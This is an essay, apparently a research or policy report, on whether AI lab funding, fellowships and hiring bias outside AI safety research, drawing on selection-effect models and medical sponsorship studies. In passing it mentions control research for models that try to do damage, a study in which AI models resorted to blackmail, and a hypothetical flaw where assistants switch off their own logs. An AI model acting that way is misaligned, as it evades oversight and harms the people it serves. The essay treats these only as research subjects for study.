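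Delaney and colleagues' prediction about model organisms looks wrong for Anthropic, which named them as one of five main areas. They had allowed for this, since Anthropic's researchers pioneered the approach. They were right to expect more interest in control, which aims to keep a model from doing damage even if it tries to. The leading paper on control came from outside the three companies, and Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would take up the idea if outsiders showed it was promising. Outside research can therefore influence a lab's agenda as well as be influenced by it.

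Safety by design still fits the prediction. Neither fellowship names it, and in 2024 the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency was already putting £59 million into one version of it. The evidence on multi-agent safety is mixed. It appears on neither fellowship's list, but Google DeepMind has since co-sponsored the call for research on interacting agents. Companies have more reason to care about multi-agent safety than they had in 2022, because they now sell agents that deal with other agents.

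### Do labs avoid research that might restrain them?

Critics could argue that labs fund research they can use but not research that might limit what they do, such as work on regulation, companies' liability for harm, and whether anyone should build more capable systems at all.

Labs do study some subjects that might lead to regulation. Better interpretability tools could encourage governments to demand explanations of how a model reached a decision, yet interpretability was the second most common subject in the 2024 mapping. Model organisms can produce alarming headlines, and Anthropic pays fellows to build them. It also lists AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, as a research area. Research on this could lead to limits on how a company treats its own models.

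A narrower version of the criticism is more convincing. Neither fellowship list names corporate accountability or the question of whether to build more capable models. OpenAI's list includes "ethics", which could cover either, and OpenAI also gave $1 million to policy projects, so it doesn't avoid policy altogether. But every topic on Anthropic's list, with the possible exception of AI welfare, is about how to make models safer on the assumption that the company will keep developing more capable ones.

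A fellowship may leave out liability law for the harmless reason that its mentors are mostly machine learning researchers, who would be poor supervisors for a thesis on it. That doesn't explain why a lab with plenty of money wouldn't fund the subject some other way.

The labs' supporters can also reply that the labs know which problems are most pressing. Their staff see models before release and learn which safeguards fail in practice. An outsider working from public information might spend a year on a fault that the next model doesn't have. This is a good argument for letting labs suggest technical topics, but a much weaker one for letting them suggest topics about accountability. Training a model gives a company no special insight into how strictly the law should treat it, and the company has a stake in the answer.

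Even on technical topics, a lab may prefer one version of a question. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies benefit from safety evaluations that look rigorous but are fairly easy to pass. An outside firm that a company pays to design evaluations may have a similar incentive, because the company can hire another firm. Delaney and colleagues therefore want governments and philanthropists to fund work on evaluations regardless of how much companies do. A subject can have many papers and still get too little independent attention.

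### OpenAI's case for research unlike its own

OpenAI has itself argued against leaving the research agenda to the labs. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, its February 2026 announcement of a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, says labs are well placed for research that needs the most capable models and a lot of computing power, but have no comparative advantage in many other useful kinds of inquiry. OpenAI wants outsiders to test different assumptions and explore ideas that may not fit any one organisation's plans. The Alignment Project's subjects include cryptography, game theory and cognitive science, which are far from the subjects of a typical lab fellowship.

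Investors hold more than one kind of asset for similar reasons. Suppose two research programmes each have a 30% chance of failing. If they would fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that both fail is 9%. If both depend on the same assumption and fail exactly when it is wrong, the chance is still 30%, so the second programme adds no protection. OpenAI makes this point about today's dominant methods, which may stop working as AI advances. If they do, it would be important to have "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" already under way elsewhere.

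This argument is sound, and it also gives reason to be wary of fellowships in which lab mentors pitch the projects. Such projects are likely to share the lab's assumptions, so they will tend to fail when the lab's own research does. OpenAI runs a mentored fellowship too, but funding both programs is consistent if the fellowship extends OpenAI's own research and the grant pays for alternatives.

OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project only partly addresses the critics' concerns. OpenAI says it had no influence on which projects were selected, which makes it harder to accuse the company of picking convenient ones. But the Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. A cryptographer and an interpretability researcher may disagree about how to do that without either of them asking whether a company should be allowed to build the system.

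### Added, displaced or unchanged

The effect of lab money depends on what would have happened without it. The money may add research that nobody would otherwise have done, displace research on another question, or pay for work that would have gone ahead anyway.

A topic's share of papers doesn't show whether a sponsor has added research, drawn researchers away from other topics, or replaced another funder. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers a year, 80 on interpretability and 20 on corporate accountability. A lab pays for another 100 interpretability papers by recruiting engineers who would otherwise have built products. Accountability falls from 20% of the field's papers to 10%, but the same 20 papers still appear. If the lab had instead hired away half of the accountability researchers, the field would have lost 10 of those papers. If the lab had paid for 30 interpretability papers that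 a foundation was about to fund, the same papers would have appeared, and the foundation would have had money left over, perhaps for accountability.

AI safety research has grown quickly. *Brainrot* puts it at about 600 papers in 2022, less than a third of the 2025 figure. During that time, a neglected topic could have lost much of its share of the research even as the number of papers on it rose.

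Fellowships for newcomers probably mostly add research, because many fellows come from other kinds of work. Funding is more likely to displace other research when a lab attracts someone who already works on a neglected question, or when a university matches a company's grant with its own money. Small amounts of free model use may often change nothing, if the researcher could have paid for it from another grant.

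Following applicants would give better evidence. A funder could compare the applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected, and record what both groups published over the next five years. If the two groups wrote similar papers, the money changed little. If the rejected applicants left safety research, the funding added to safety research. If they studied accountability while the successful applicants moved to the lab's topics, the funding displaced work on accountability. OpenAI reportedly rejected nearly everyone who applied for its Superalignment grants, so there should be plenty of people to follow. The Alignment Project also has reviewed proposals that it could rank. The funders hold these records and could share them with outside researchers in confidence.

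A study that followed applicants would miss people who changed topic before applying and students who learned the funded methods later. Researchers could capture both groups by tracking topics instead, as Myers did when he compared medical terms named in an NIH call with terms that no call had named. An equivalent test might count papers on weak-to-strong generalisation before and after OpenAI's December 2023 call for proposals. The result would be hard to interpret because OpenAI's own researchers published a paper on the topic that same month, and that paper, rather than the funding, may have prompted later work.

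## Do fellowships build an outside field or recruit for the labs?

A sponsor can also change outside research by hiring the people who do it. Anthropic describes a suitable fellow as someone who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic", although it does not promise fellows a job. If a lab hires many of the people it trains, its fellowship may leave the outside field smaller than it would be without the program.

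### How many fellows does Anthropic hire?

In January 2026 Anthropic said that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer, and by July it put the figure at 25–50%. Both figures are for offers, whereas its November figure of over 35% is for people who took a job.

The 25–50% figure is probably the range from the lowest cohort to the highest. If so, "over 40%" could have been the average at the time. Small cohorts may explain some of the spread. Anthropic planned its pilot for only 10 to 15 fellows, so one extra offer would have moved that cohort's rate by 7 to 10 percentage points.

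Few fellows seem to decline the company's job offers. If no more than half of them received an offer and over 35% joined, then at least 70% of those with an offer accepted it. The acceptance rate could be lower, because some fellows may have joined later through an ordinary application. Out of about 200 fellows, 35% is 70 people, or somewhat fewer if some of the 200 haven't finished yet.

Even 35% may understate recruiting, because Anthropic counts people who joined "to work full-time on AI safety", and the company now has fellows in other areas too. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*, a September 2026 notice to engineering students, lists separate tracks for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and for the performance of machine learning systems. Some of that work may help safety, but a company that only wanted to build up outside safety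 research would have little reason to offer a performance track.

On the other hand, Anthropic probably values the fellows' research as well as the recruits. At roughly $127,000 per fellow and a hiring rate of 35%, it spends about $363,000 for each person it hires, which would be expensive if recruiting were the programme's only purpose. It also gets four months of research from every fellow, including those it doesn't hire.

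### Where MATS alumni go

MATS is the most useful comparison because it is a nonprofit and no single lab runs it. Its latest alumni survey, from the third quarter of 2025, received 123 responses. MATS doesn't state a response rate, but it counted 446 fellows in total around the start of 2026, which implies about 28%. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond.

The survey's figures on employers are hard to believe. MATS sorted 106 of the respondents by cohort, and its percentages imply that about 81% worked at frontier labs and 95% at AI safety organisations. These groups could overlap if a lab's safety team counts as a safety organisation. But the figures also put all 18 people in the most recent cohort at frontier labs, when they had at most just finished the main programme. The 81% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of MATS alumni who join labs. The survey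 also covered jobs in government and universities, but any shares for those would be unreliable too, because there were so few respondents and the coding is doubtful.

MATS's headline numbers don't separate lab jobs from other jobs either. MATS says that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work on AI safety or security, including more than 200 at employers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, the think tank RAND, and the research organisations METR and Redwood. Lab employees could make up most of that total or only a small part of it.

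An older survey is clearer about the kind of work alumni do. In 2024, 72 people responded, 46% of the alumni from the first four programmes. Richards, who summarised the results for MATS, reports these shares:

| Current work | Share of 72 respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Job or internship in AI alignment or control | 49% |
| Independent alignment research | 29% |
| Job or internship in AI capabilities | 1.4% |

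The 1.4% working on capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful, was one person out of 72. MATS later disclosed that two more alumni in capabilities jobs had replied too late to be counted in the percentages. People who leave safety research also have less reason to fill in a survey about it, so the true share in capabilities work was probably higher. The alignment jobs could be at labs or outside them, but the 29% doing independent research were still outside.

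Results were similar for a smaller group of 36 people who had stayed on for an extension of the MATS programme in 2024. When MATS followed up about five months later, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, and 33% of the group were doing independent research.

MATS has also helped create new outside employers. About 10% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 have co-founded AI safety start-ups, including Apollo Research, one of the organisations that examine OpenAI's models. Apollo's chief executive says it almost certainly wouldn't have existed without MATS. Even a few organisations like this can do more for outside research than the same number of individual researchers, because an organisation can hire and train others.

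However, labs have some influence over MATS fellows even though they don't run the programme. Their staff act as mentors, and in late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, some of them from labs, to find out how to prepare people for the jobs on offer. When the 2025 survey asked alumni how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A fellow who needs that reference has a reason to stay on good terms with her mentor, even if the mentor's employer has never paid her.

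### Why a possible job matters more than a stipend

A fellow can normally expect her stipend whatever she finds, but a job offer depends on the opinion people at the lab form of her while she is doing the research.

A lab job also pays far more than a fellowship. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd estimates that a junior software engineer at a frontier lab earns around $350,000 a year. Over three years, that is about $1.05 million, nearly 16 times an Anthropic fellow's $66,700 stipend.

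That comparison exaggerates the incentive, because a fellow who annoys the lab risks only the difference between its pay and the pay at her next-best job. Kidd puts the pay of research scientists at the nonprofit FAR.AI at $100,000–170,000, and that of most roles at METR at more than $300,000.

Suppose she is about to publish a critical paper and believes it would cut her chance of an offer from 40% to 30%. The expected cost to her is 10% of the difference in pay:

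| Next-best job | Yearly pay | Difference from lab pay over three years | Expected cost of publishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FAR.AI, bottom of range | $100,000 | $750,000 | $75,000 |
| FAR.AI, top of range | $170,000 | $540,000 | $54,000 |
| METR | $300,000 | $150,000 | $15,000 |

If her alternative is the lowest-paid job, one paper costs her more than the whole stipend. If her alternative is a job at METR, the paper costs her about four weeks' stipend, which many people would accept for an important result. Well-paid jobs outside the labs therefore protect a fellow's independence even if she never takes one. The new MATS Residency may help. Larkin reports that it pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year for up to two years of largely independent research, but it has room for only 30 people a year.

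These sums are rough because Kidd was giving informal estimates and the ten-point drop is invented. It also isn't clear whether his lab figure includes company shares, which nonprofits can't offer. If it doesn't, the difference could be much larger. Visas also matter to some fellows. Anthropic sponsors them for employees but not for fellows, so a foreign researcher whose work permit is about to run out may need the offer to stay in the country.

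The calculation also assumes that criticism hurts her chances, but that depends on what she criticises. Finding a serious flaw in a model may help them, and the blackmail study reflected well on the fellows who ran it. Arguing in a paper that the lab broke a public promise, or should pay for harm its models cause, is riskier. Such a paper shows none of the technical skills the team is hiring for, and it may embarrass the people who decide whom to hire. The hope of a job therefore probably discourages criticism of a lab's conduct much more than criticism of its models.

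The same hope may affect people who never become fellows. Larkin cites an estimate that Anthropic accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants. Many of those rejected will presumably apply again, there or at another lab, and some may choose their next project with those applications in mind.

### Does the outside field gain or lose?

Critics can argue that whenever a lab hires a fellow, the outside field loses a researcher and perhaps a future critic. Supporters can reply that a hired fellow may do more for safety inside the lab, where she can study a model before its release and argue for changes to it. Fellows who aren't hired remain outside with better training and a paper from the fellowship.

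How much a researcher gains by joining a lab depends on her subject. Kidd says people outside the labs do excellent interpretability research on openly available models, which are now about as capable as the best models of a year or so earlier. He thinks work on overseeing very capable systems needs the newest models more. An interpretability researcher who joins a lab may therefore gain a higher salary but little that improves her research, while someone who studies oversight may be able to run experiments that nobody outside the labs could.

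A fellowship can enlarge the outside field even if a lab hires many of its fellows. Suppose Anthropic hires 70 of 200 fellows and the other 130 go into outside safety research. The outside field grows if fewer than 130 of the 200, or 65%, would have gone into it without the fellowship. If only half of the 130 go into outside research, because the rest join other labs or leave safety research, the threshold falls to about a third of the 200.

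Anthropic says it has helped "many more" fellows into safety jobs at other organisations, but it gives no number and doesn't say whether those organisations include rival labs. Many of the newcomers would probably have stayed in other careers without the fellowship, but people who get through such a competitive selection could often have found a place on another safety programme. On balance, the fellowship probably adds outside researchers, but fewer than the 130 fellows who aren't hired.

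The number of researchers may matter less than which ones leave. Anthropic presumably makes offers to the fellows it rates most highly. Kidd says safety organisations have money and vacancies but struggle to find people good enough to be worth the extra management, and they especially want those who could soon lead a team. An outside organisation that loses one such person may also be unable to supervise several newcomers. Kidd also says Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year, while FAR.AI was doubling and the whole field was growing by about 25%. At those rates, Anthropic's team would take a growing share of the people in the field.

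Universities face the same competition. The usual worry is about companies hiring professors and new PhDs, but safety programmes can reach people earlier. About 20% of MATS fellows don't yet have a bachelor's degree, and only about 15% have a doctorate. For a talented undergraduate, a few months with a mentor can now lead to a lab salary, while a doctorate takes years and pays much less. Someone who stays in academia may also not find a post in AI safety. One MATS alumnus in the 2024 survey was a postdoctoral researcher on an unrelated subject and thought about alignment in their spare time.

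Early hiring by labs could weaken outside research later, even if it does little damage now. Kidd says that most of the prominent people who open up new lines of safety research spent a long time in science PhDs, though some learned at specialist institutes instead. If labs hire such people at 22, before they do a PhD, the field gains capable engineers straight away but may end up with fewer academics who can start a new line of research and train students in it. The concern shouldn't be overstated, because MATS reports that its fellows have a median age of 27, so many have had time for some postgraduate study or a first career.

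## Can funding bias a field in which every researcher is honest?

The hope of a job can affect a researcher's own judgement. A sponsor can also bias a field through a selection effect, by choosing which researchers to fund, without changing how any of them thinks or works. Similarly, a farmer who breeds only from the whitest sheep will end up with a whiter flock, though no sheep has changed colour.

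### A worked example

Suppose 100 research groups test AI assistants for a flaw, such as switching off their own logs. Half run long sessions, and 60% of their studies report the flaw. The other half run short sessions, and 20% of their studies do. Both methods are respectable, since long sessions expose more flaws, while short ones are cheaper and closer to what most customers do. If every group completes one study a year, 40 of the 100 studies report the flaw.

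Now a sponsor that prefers fewer reports of flaws gives the short-session groups enough money to double their output and asks for nothing in return. At the end of each year, new groups replace the old ones and copy their methods in proportion to output, so if one method produced two-thirds of the studies, two-thirds of the new groups use it.

| | Long-session groups | Short-session groups | Studies | Studies reporting a flaw | Share |
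| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No sponsor | 50 | 50 | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Year 1 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| Year 2 | 33 | 67 | 167 | 47 | 28% |
| Year 3 | 20 | 80 | 180 | 44 | 24% |

If x is the share of groups using short sessions, next year's share is 2x/(1 + x). The ratio of short-session to long-session groups therefore doubles every year, from 1:1 to 2:1 to 4:1, and the share of studies reporting a flaw falls toward 20%. No researcher has cheated, and an auditor who rechecked every study would find nothing wrong.

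The number of studies reporting a flaw rises at first and never drops below 40, because the sponsor is paying for extra work. A reader who only wants to know whether the flaw exists is no worse off, but one who averages the published studies to judge how common it is will be misled. Long-session studies also fall from 50 a year to 20, which would be a serious loss if some faults appear only in long sessions.

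The bias grows this quickly only because every group is replaced each year. If only a tenth were replaced each year, the share would take about 23 years, instead of two, to fall from 33% to 24%.

### Holman and Bruner's model

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner 2017) simulated this process in more detail, with a community of 20 researchers. Holman and Bruner adapted a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman in which researchers choose between two options. In their version, the options are giving patients a drug and giving them nothing, and giving them nothing is better.

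In each round, a researcher tests the option she thinks is better and counts the successes. She then updates her beliefs on her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with, using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

Holman and Bruner mainly added variation in researchers' methods. Two researchers may give the same drug but count different outcomes as successes, so each has her own success rates, scattered around the true ones.

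| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pA | True success rate without the drug | 0.50 |
| pB | True success rate with the drug | 0.45 |
| σ² | How widely researchers' success rates vary around the true rates | From 0 upwards |
| E | Trials a researcher runs per round | 50 to 100 at the start |
| T | How far above pB a researcher's success rate with the drug must be before the sponsor funds her | 0.03 |
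| F | Extra trials per round for a funded researcher | 0, 20 or 100 |
| e | Chance per round that one researcher leaves | 0.02 |

With these values, the sponsor funds anyone whose method gives the drug a success rate above 48%. When a researcher leaves, a newcomer replaces her and copies the method of one of the others. The chance of copying a particular researcher is her E divided by the total E of everyone the newcomer could copy. Funding therefore helps a method both because its users produce more of the evidence that colleagues see now and because they are more likely to train the next generation.

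Even small amounts of funding made the community noticeably less likely to settle on the better option, and larger amounts made it less likely still. The sponsor had no such effect when everyone used the same method, because it had no choice of methods to fund. Varied methods did some harm even without a sponsor, because some researchers' methods favoured the drug by chance and their results misled the others.

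The researchers in this model are honest, but they never ask why a colleague keeps getting different results from the same drug. Real scientists often argue about methods, so the model probably overstates how long a community would keep pooling incompatible results.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object instead that the sponsor in Holman and Bruner's model knows every researcher's success rates in advance, which no real company could. They therefore built a model with 100 researchers in which the sponsor learns by trial and error. It becomes more likely to fund a researcher again after a favourable result and less likely after an unfavourable one, and it learns nothing about researchers it hasn't funded.

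The sponsor still disrupted the consensus, and when methods varied a lot it could push the community to the wrong conclusion. It had to make half of its choices at random, because otherwise it committed too early to researchers who had produced one or two lucky results. Researchers in this model don't copy each other's methods, so a sponsor can shift beliefs even without imitation. But the model makes the sponsor unusually powerful, because it can fund as many researchers as it likes and only funded researchers produce results.

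### The heart-rhythm drugs

Holman and Bruner based their model on a medical disaster. In the 1970s and 1980s, many doctors believed that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown had proposed the idea but warned that the drugs could make some patients worse. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged the drugs by whether those patients survived. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle instead measured whether the drugs made the heartbeat more regular, which took only days or weeks. A survival study took years and cost far more.

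Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker measure. Manufacturers convened a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. The quicker measure gradually became the default, even among researchers with no industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, showed that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate, the drugs had caused tens of thousands of deaths, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

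Morganroth had favoured the same methods before he worked with industry, so the money hadn't changed his mind. Many industry-funded researchers also played leading roles in the trial that exposed the danger. These facts are hard to explain by corruption, but they fit selection well.

Yet selection may not have been the main cause. Researchers need publications, so they would probably have favored a measure that gives an answer in weeks over one that takes years even if no company had paid for the work. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) uses a related model, with no sponsor, to study how selection among research groups affects their willingness to take risks. The theory was also very plausible. According to a column in Sensible Medicine, doctors had studies linking irregular heartbeats to higher death rates, and drugs that suppressed those heartbeats, so treatment "made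 perfect sense".

The process was also harsher than it is in the model. After Winkle identified potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Other researchers could have learned from his experience what kind of finding would lead companies to stop funding them. The case therefore shows that selection can contribute to a disaster, but it doesn't separate the effect of selection from the effect of pressure on individuals.

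### Misleading policymakers with genuine results

A company can also mislead people without funding any research. In 1954 a research committee set up by US tobacco companies sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet emphasising the studies that suited the industry. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner modelled this tactic, which they call selective sharing, in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018).

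In one model, scientists compare an old treatment that works 50% of the time with a new one that works slightly more often, say 55%. The scientists know only that the new treatment is either a bit better or a bit worse. Those who think it is better test it on a fixed number of patients each round, and all the scientists update their beliefs by Bayes's rule. Policymakers run no tests, start out sceptical of the new treatment, and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist reads every study and, without altering any results, forwards to the policymakers only the studies in which the new treatment did badly.

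On average, a policymaker's belief that the new treatment is better changes each round as follows:

new belief = old belief × effect of the scientists × effect of the propagandist

The scientists' effect averages more than 1 and the propagandist's less than 1, so the result depends on which effect is stronger. Under many settings, the scientists became more than 99% sure of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite.

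The propagandist depends on unlucky studies, and small studies are unlucky more often. A short calculation gives the chance that fewer than half the patients in a study respond to the new treatment, even though it is the better one:

| True success rate | Patients per study | Chance of a misleading result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 10 | 26% |
| 55% | 100 | 13% |
| 55% | 1,000 | Under 0.1% |
| 70% | 10 | 5% |

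If 20 scientists each test the new treatment on ten patients, about five will get a misleading result. With 100 scientists, the propagandist has about 26 such results to forward. A larger field can therefore leave policymakers worse informed if they still listen to the same few people. Policymakers who listen to more scientists are harder to mislead.

Weatherall and colleagues also considered a propagandist that runs its own studies and publishes only the convenient ones. Here, extra independent scientists always help, because they add evidence without giving the propagandist more to choose from. The propagandist does best by running the smallest studies it can. A single trial with 1,000 patients would almost certainly favour the new treatment, but 1,000 trials with one patient each would produce about 450 failures, which the propagandist could publish.

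If a company first pays for more studies by researchers whose methods suit it, it will have more favourable results to share selectively. People can also filter evidence without meaning to mislead anyone. When Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist in their model with a journalist who reported one study from each side every round, policymakers still reached the truth, but often much more slowly.

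The policymakers in the model are rational in a limited sense. They apply Bayes's rule correctly to each result, but they treat the propagandist's selection as a fair sample. Suppose a policymaker knows that 20 ten-patient studies took place and that a company has forwarded all five bad results. If the new treatment were worse, with a 45% success rate, she would expect about ten bad results, so seeing only five should make her more confident in the treatment. To reason this way, she has to know how many studies took place and that the company is filtering them.

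Weatherall and colleagues, crediting David Manheim, accept that readers could adjust for filtering, but they caution that some reasonable-looking rules for distrusting sources can leave a community permanently polarised. It can also be hard to tell who has a vested interest. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that five of the seventeen authors of an article on science-based AI policy had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose.

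### How well the models fit AI safety

Nobody appears to have tested either model on AI safety. The closest work is on technology research more generally. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that selective funding can have lasting effects in that field because funded scientists rise to senior positions and their methods gain prestige. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) examines how far companies concentrate their support on particular researchers.

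Methods in AI safety research vary enough for selection among them to be possible. Researchers can test the same assistant in long or short sessions, with or without tools, and under a strict or lenient definition of failure. No single method has become standard.

Methods probably also spread quickly in AI safety. The field has grown so fast that many of its researchers may be fairly new. A fellow with four months to produce a paper has good reason to use her mentor's code. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that researchers tend to borrow study designs from earlier work, so a biased design can spread even to independent studies. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that papers with industry funding increasingly cite one another and cite unfunded work less. Researchers can cite a paper without copying its method, but they are unlikely to copy methods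 from papers they don't read.

Some evidence supports the assumption that funding raises output. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites a 2005 study by Gulbrandsen and Smeby, which found that academics with industry funding publish more. But companies may prefer to fund academics who are already productive, in which case the money explains only part of the difference.

The assumption about funders fits less well because the labs are not AI safety's main funders, although the field does depend on a few large ones. A lab would therefore struggle to double the output of half the field, though it could have a large effect on a narrow topic where it supplies the mentors and computing power. A foundation can also bias the field through the researchers it selects. If it preferred those whose methods tend to reveal dangers, the published studies would make AI look more dangerous than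 it is.

A bigger difference is that a drug company gains nothing from a study that makes its drug look bad, whereas a lab often wants to find flaws before customers or attackers do. If the sponsor in the worked example doubled the output of the long-session groups instead, the share of studies reporting a flaw would rise from 40% to 47%, 52% and 56%. A lab might also be glad to fund tests that expose flaws in its rivals' models. But this argument applies mainly to flaws a lab can fix, and is much less reassuring about findings that would delay a release or suggest that a whole type of product is unsafe.

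AI researchers can also correct one another much faster than cardiologists could. Anyone can download an open model, run long and short sessions on it, and see within days that the two methods give different results. In the heart-drug case, researchers needed years of survival data to discover that the quicker measure was misleading. Selection is therefore most worrying where replication is slow or impossible, as it is for unreleased models and for harms that appear only after years of use.

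### What reduces the bias

Rules about individual conduct can't prevent a selection effect. Holman and Bruner support guidance that recommends protecting whistle-blowers, guaranteeing freedom to publish and having an independent third party oversee the work when researchers accept industry money. But they point out that a field could follow this guidance perfectly and still end up biased. In the heart-drug case, for example, there was no misconduct for a whistle-blower to report.

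However, selection can be detectable across a group of studies. If a sponsor's grantees already used methods that favoured it before they received any money, and rejected applicants did not, the sponsor may be selecting for those methods, whether deliberately or not. Readers can also guard against this bias by grouping studies by method. In the worked example, the 60% and 20% rates never change, so a reader who looks at long-session and short-session studies separately won't be misled by the falling average.

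Another funder can reduce the bias, but only if it chooses what to fund on different grounds from the sponsor. In the worked example, the sponsor's funding alone would lower the share of studies reporting a flaw from 40% to 33% in the first year. Suppose a public agency can pay for 50 extra studies that year. If it funds the most productive groups, all its money goes to groups the sponsor already supports, and the share falls further, to 30%. If it spreads the money evenly, the share is 35%. If it pays only for long-session studies, the share returns to 40%.

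Holman and Bruner found the same pattern when they added a public funder that supported anyone who ran more than 75 trials a round. With starting outputs spread evenly between 50 and 100 trials, half of the unsponsored researchers would qualify, compared with 90% of those who got an extra 20 trials from industry. The public funder's rule made the bias worse, but the bias shrank when the funder ignored trials that industry had paid for.

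Public funders that favour applicants with an industrial partner resemble the harmful version. Kirkham suggests that they should choose the projects first and find the partners afterwards.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto doubt that a public funder could reliably identify which work industry had paid for, since researchers often fail to disclose it. They propose choosing some grantees by lottery. In their simulations, a funder that chose at random counteracted the industry sponsor's influence, although the sponsor could still bias the field if researchers' methods varied enough. Most lottery proposals screen out weak applications before the draw.

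A lottery may lower the quality of the funded work if past results are a good guide to future ones. In *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, another simulation study, choosing at random did much better than choosing by past record when the range of possible projects was large, but slightly worse when it was small. AI safety has many untested approaches, so it is probably closer to the first case.

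Encouraging more varied methods is not enough, because it also gives a sponsor more methods to choose from. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) adds that maintaining many approaches can do harm if it stops a community from agreeing on one that works. Variety helps most when a funder without the sponsor's preferences keeps paying for the methods the sponsor doesn't fund, and researchers compare the methods on the same model.

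Funding a variety of methods also conflicts with the advice of Weatherall and colleagues, who want funders to support a few large studies rather than many small ones, so that a propagandist has fewer results that mislead by chance to share. A funder that followed this advice strictly might support only one or two methods. Weatherall and colleagues also suggest that scientists could combine their smaller studies before publishing. For example, ten groups could each run their preferred test on the same model and publish all the results together. This would preserve the variety of methods and make it harder to quote one convenient result alone.

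## Do sponsored studies reach different findings?

The best evidence on whether sponsors get the results they want comes from medicine. Companies and public bodies often fund trials of similar treatments, so researchers can compare the results of company-funded and publicly funded trials. A difference between the two groups on the same question is a findings effect. It can come from selection, as with the heart-rhythm drugs, from pressure, or from choices researchers make without noticing, and the comparison alone doesn't show which.

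### Drug and device studies

The main review of this evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), published by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research. Cochrane doesn't appear to have updated it since. The review covers 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

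The team reported most of its results as risk ratios. A risk ratio is the probability of an outcome in one group divided by its probability in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a drug works, a risk ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did.

| Outcome, sponsored compared with other studies | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
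| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their data less often. If results and conclusions agree in 90 of 100 independent studies, a ratio of 0.83 implies that they agree in about 75 of 100 sponsored ones. For example, researchers might find that a drug helps slightly and makes many patients sick, but still call it effective and well tolerated.

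The evidence on harms is much weaker. The confidence interval runs from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies could be a third less likely to report reassuring results on harms, or nearly three times as likely. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that an earlier version of the review concluded that sponsored studies were less likely to find harms. This uncertainty matters for AI safety because most safety research is about harms. The best-supported medical result is about whether treatments work, which is closer to testing whether a safeguard works than to searching for dangerous behaviour.

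Poor research practice doesn't explain the gap. Lundh's team checked how studies assigned patients to treatments, whether they lost track of patients, and whether they reported only some of their outcomes. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on these measures and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment.

These checks cover how carefully researchers carried out a study, but not whether they asked a fair question. A company could run a perfectly randomised and blinded trial that compares its drug with too low a dose of a rival's. Similarly, a lab-funded team could test a new safeguard only against jailbreaks that were already public when the lab designed it. Every number in the paper would be right, but the safeguard would look stronger than it is. Lisa Bero, one of the review's authors, said there was "no validated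 way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases", according to Medical Xpress (2017).

The choice of which drugs to test could also explain part of the gap, without any bias. Companies drop many drugs after disappointing early tests, so the drugs they take into large trials may be more likely to work than those that public funders test. This wouldn't explain why authors draw conclusions that their own results don't support, although the evidence for that mismatch comes from only six papers.

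*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* gives more recent figures. Among 409 highly cited trials with industry funding, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Trials funded only by industry were therefore about 1.15 times as likely to favour the sponsor (the risk ratio). The study reports an odds ratio of 2.9, which is larger because it compares the number of favourable results per unfavourable one, about 11.6 in the first group and 4.0 in the second. Both groups had some industry money, so the study doesn't show how industry funding compares with none. Successful trials may also be overrepresented in this sample, since journals and readers may give them more attention.

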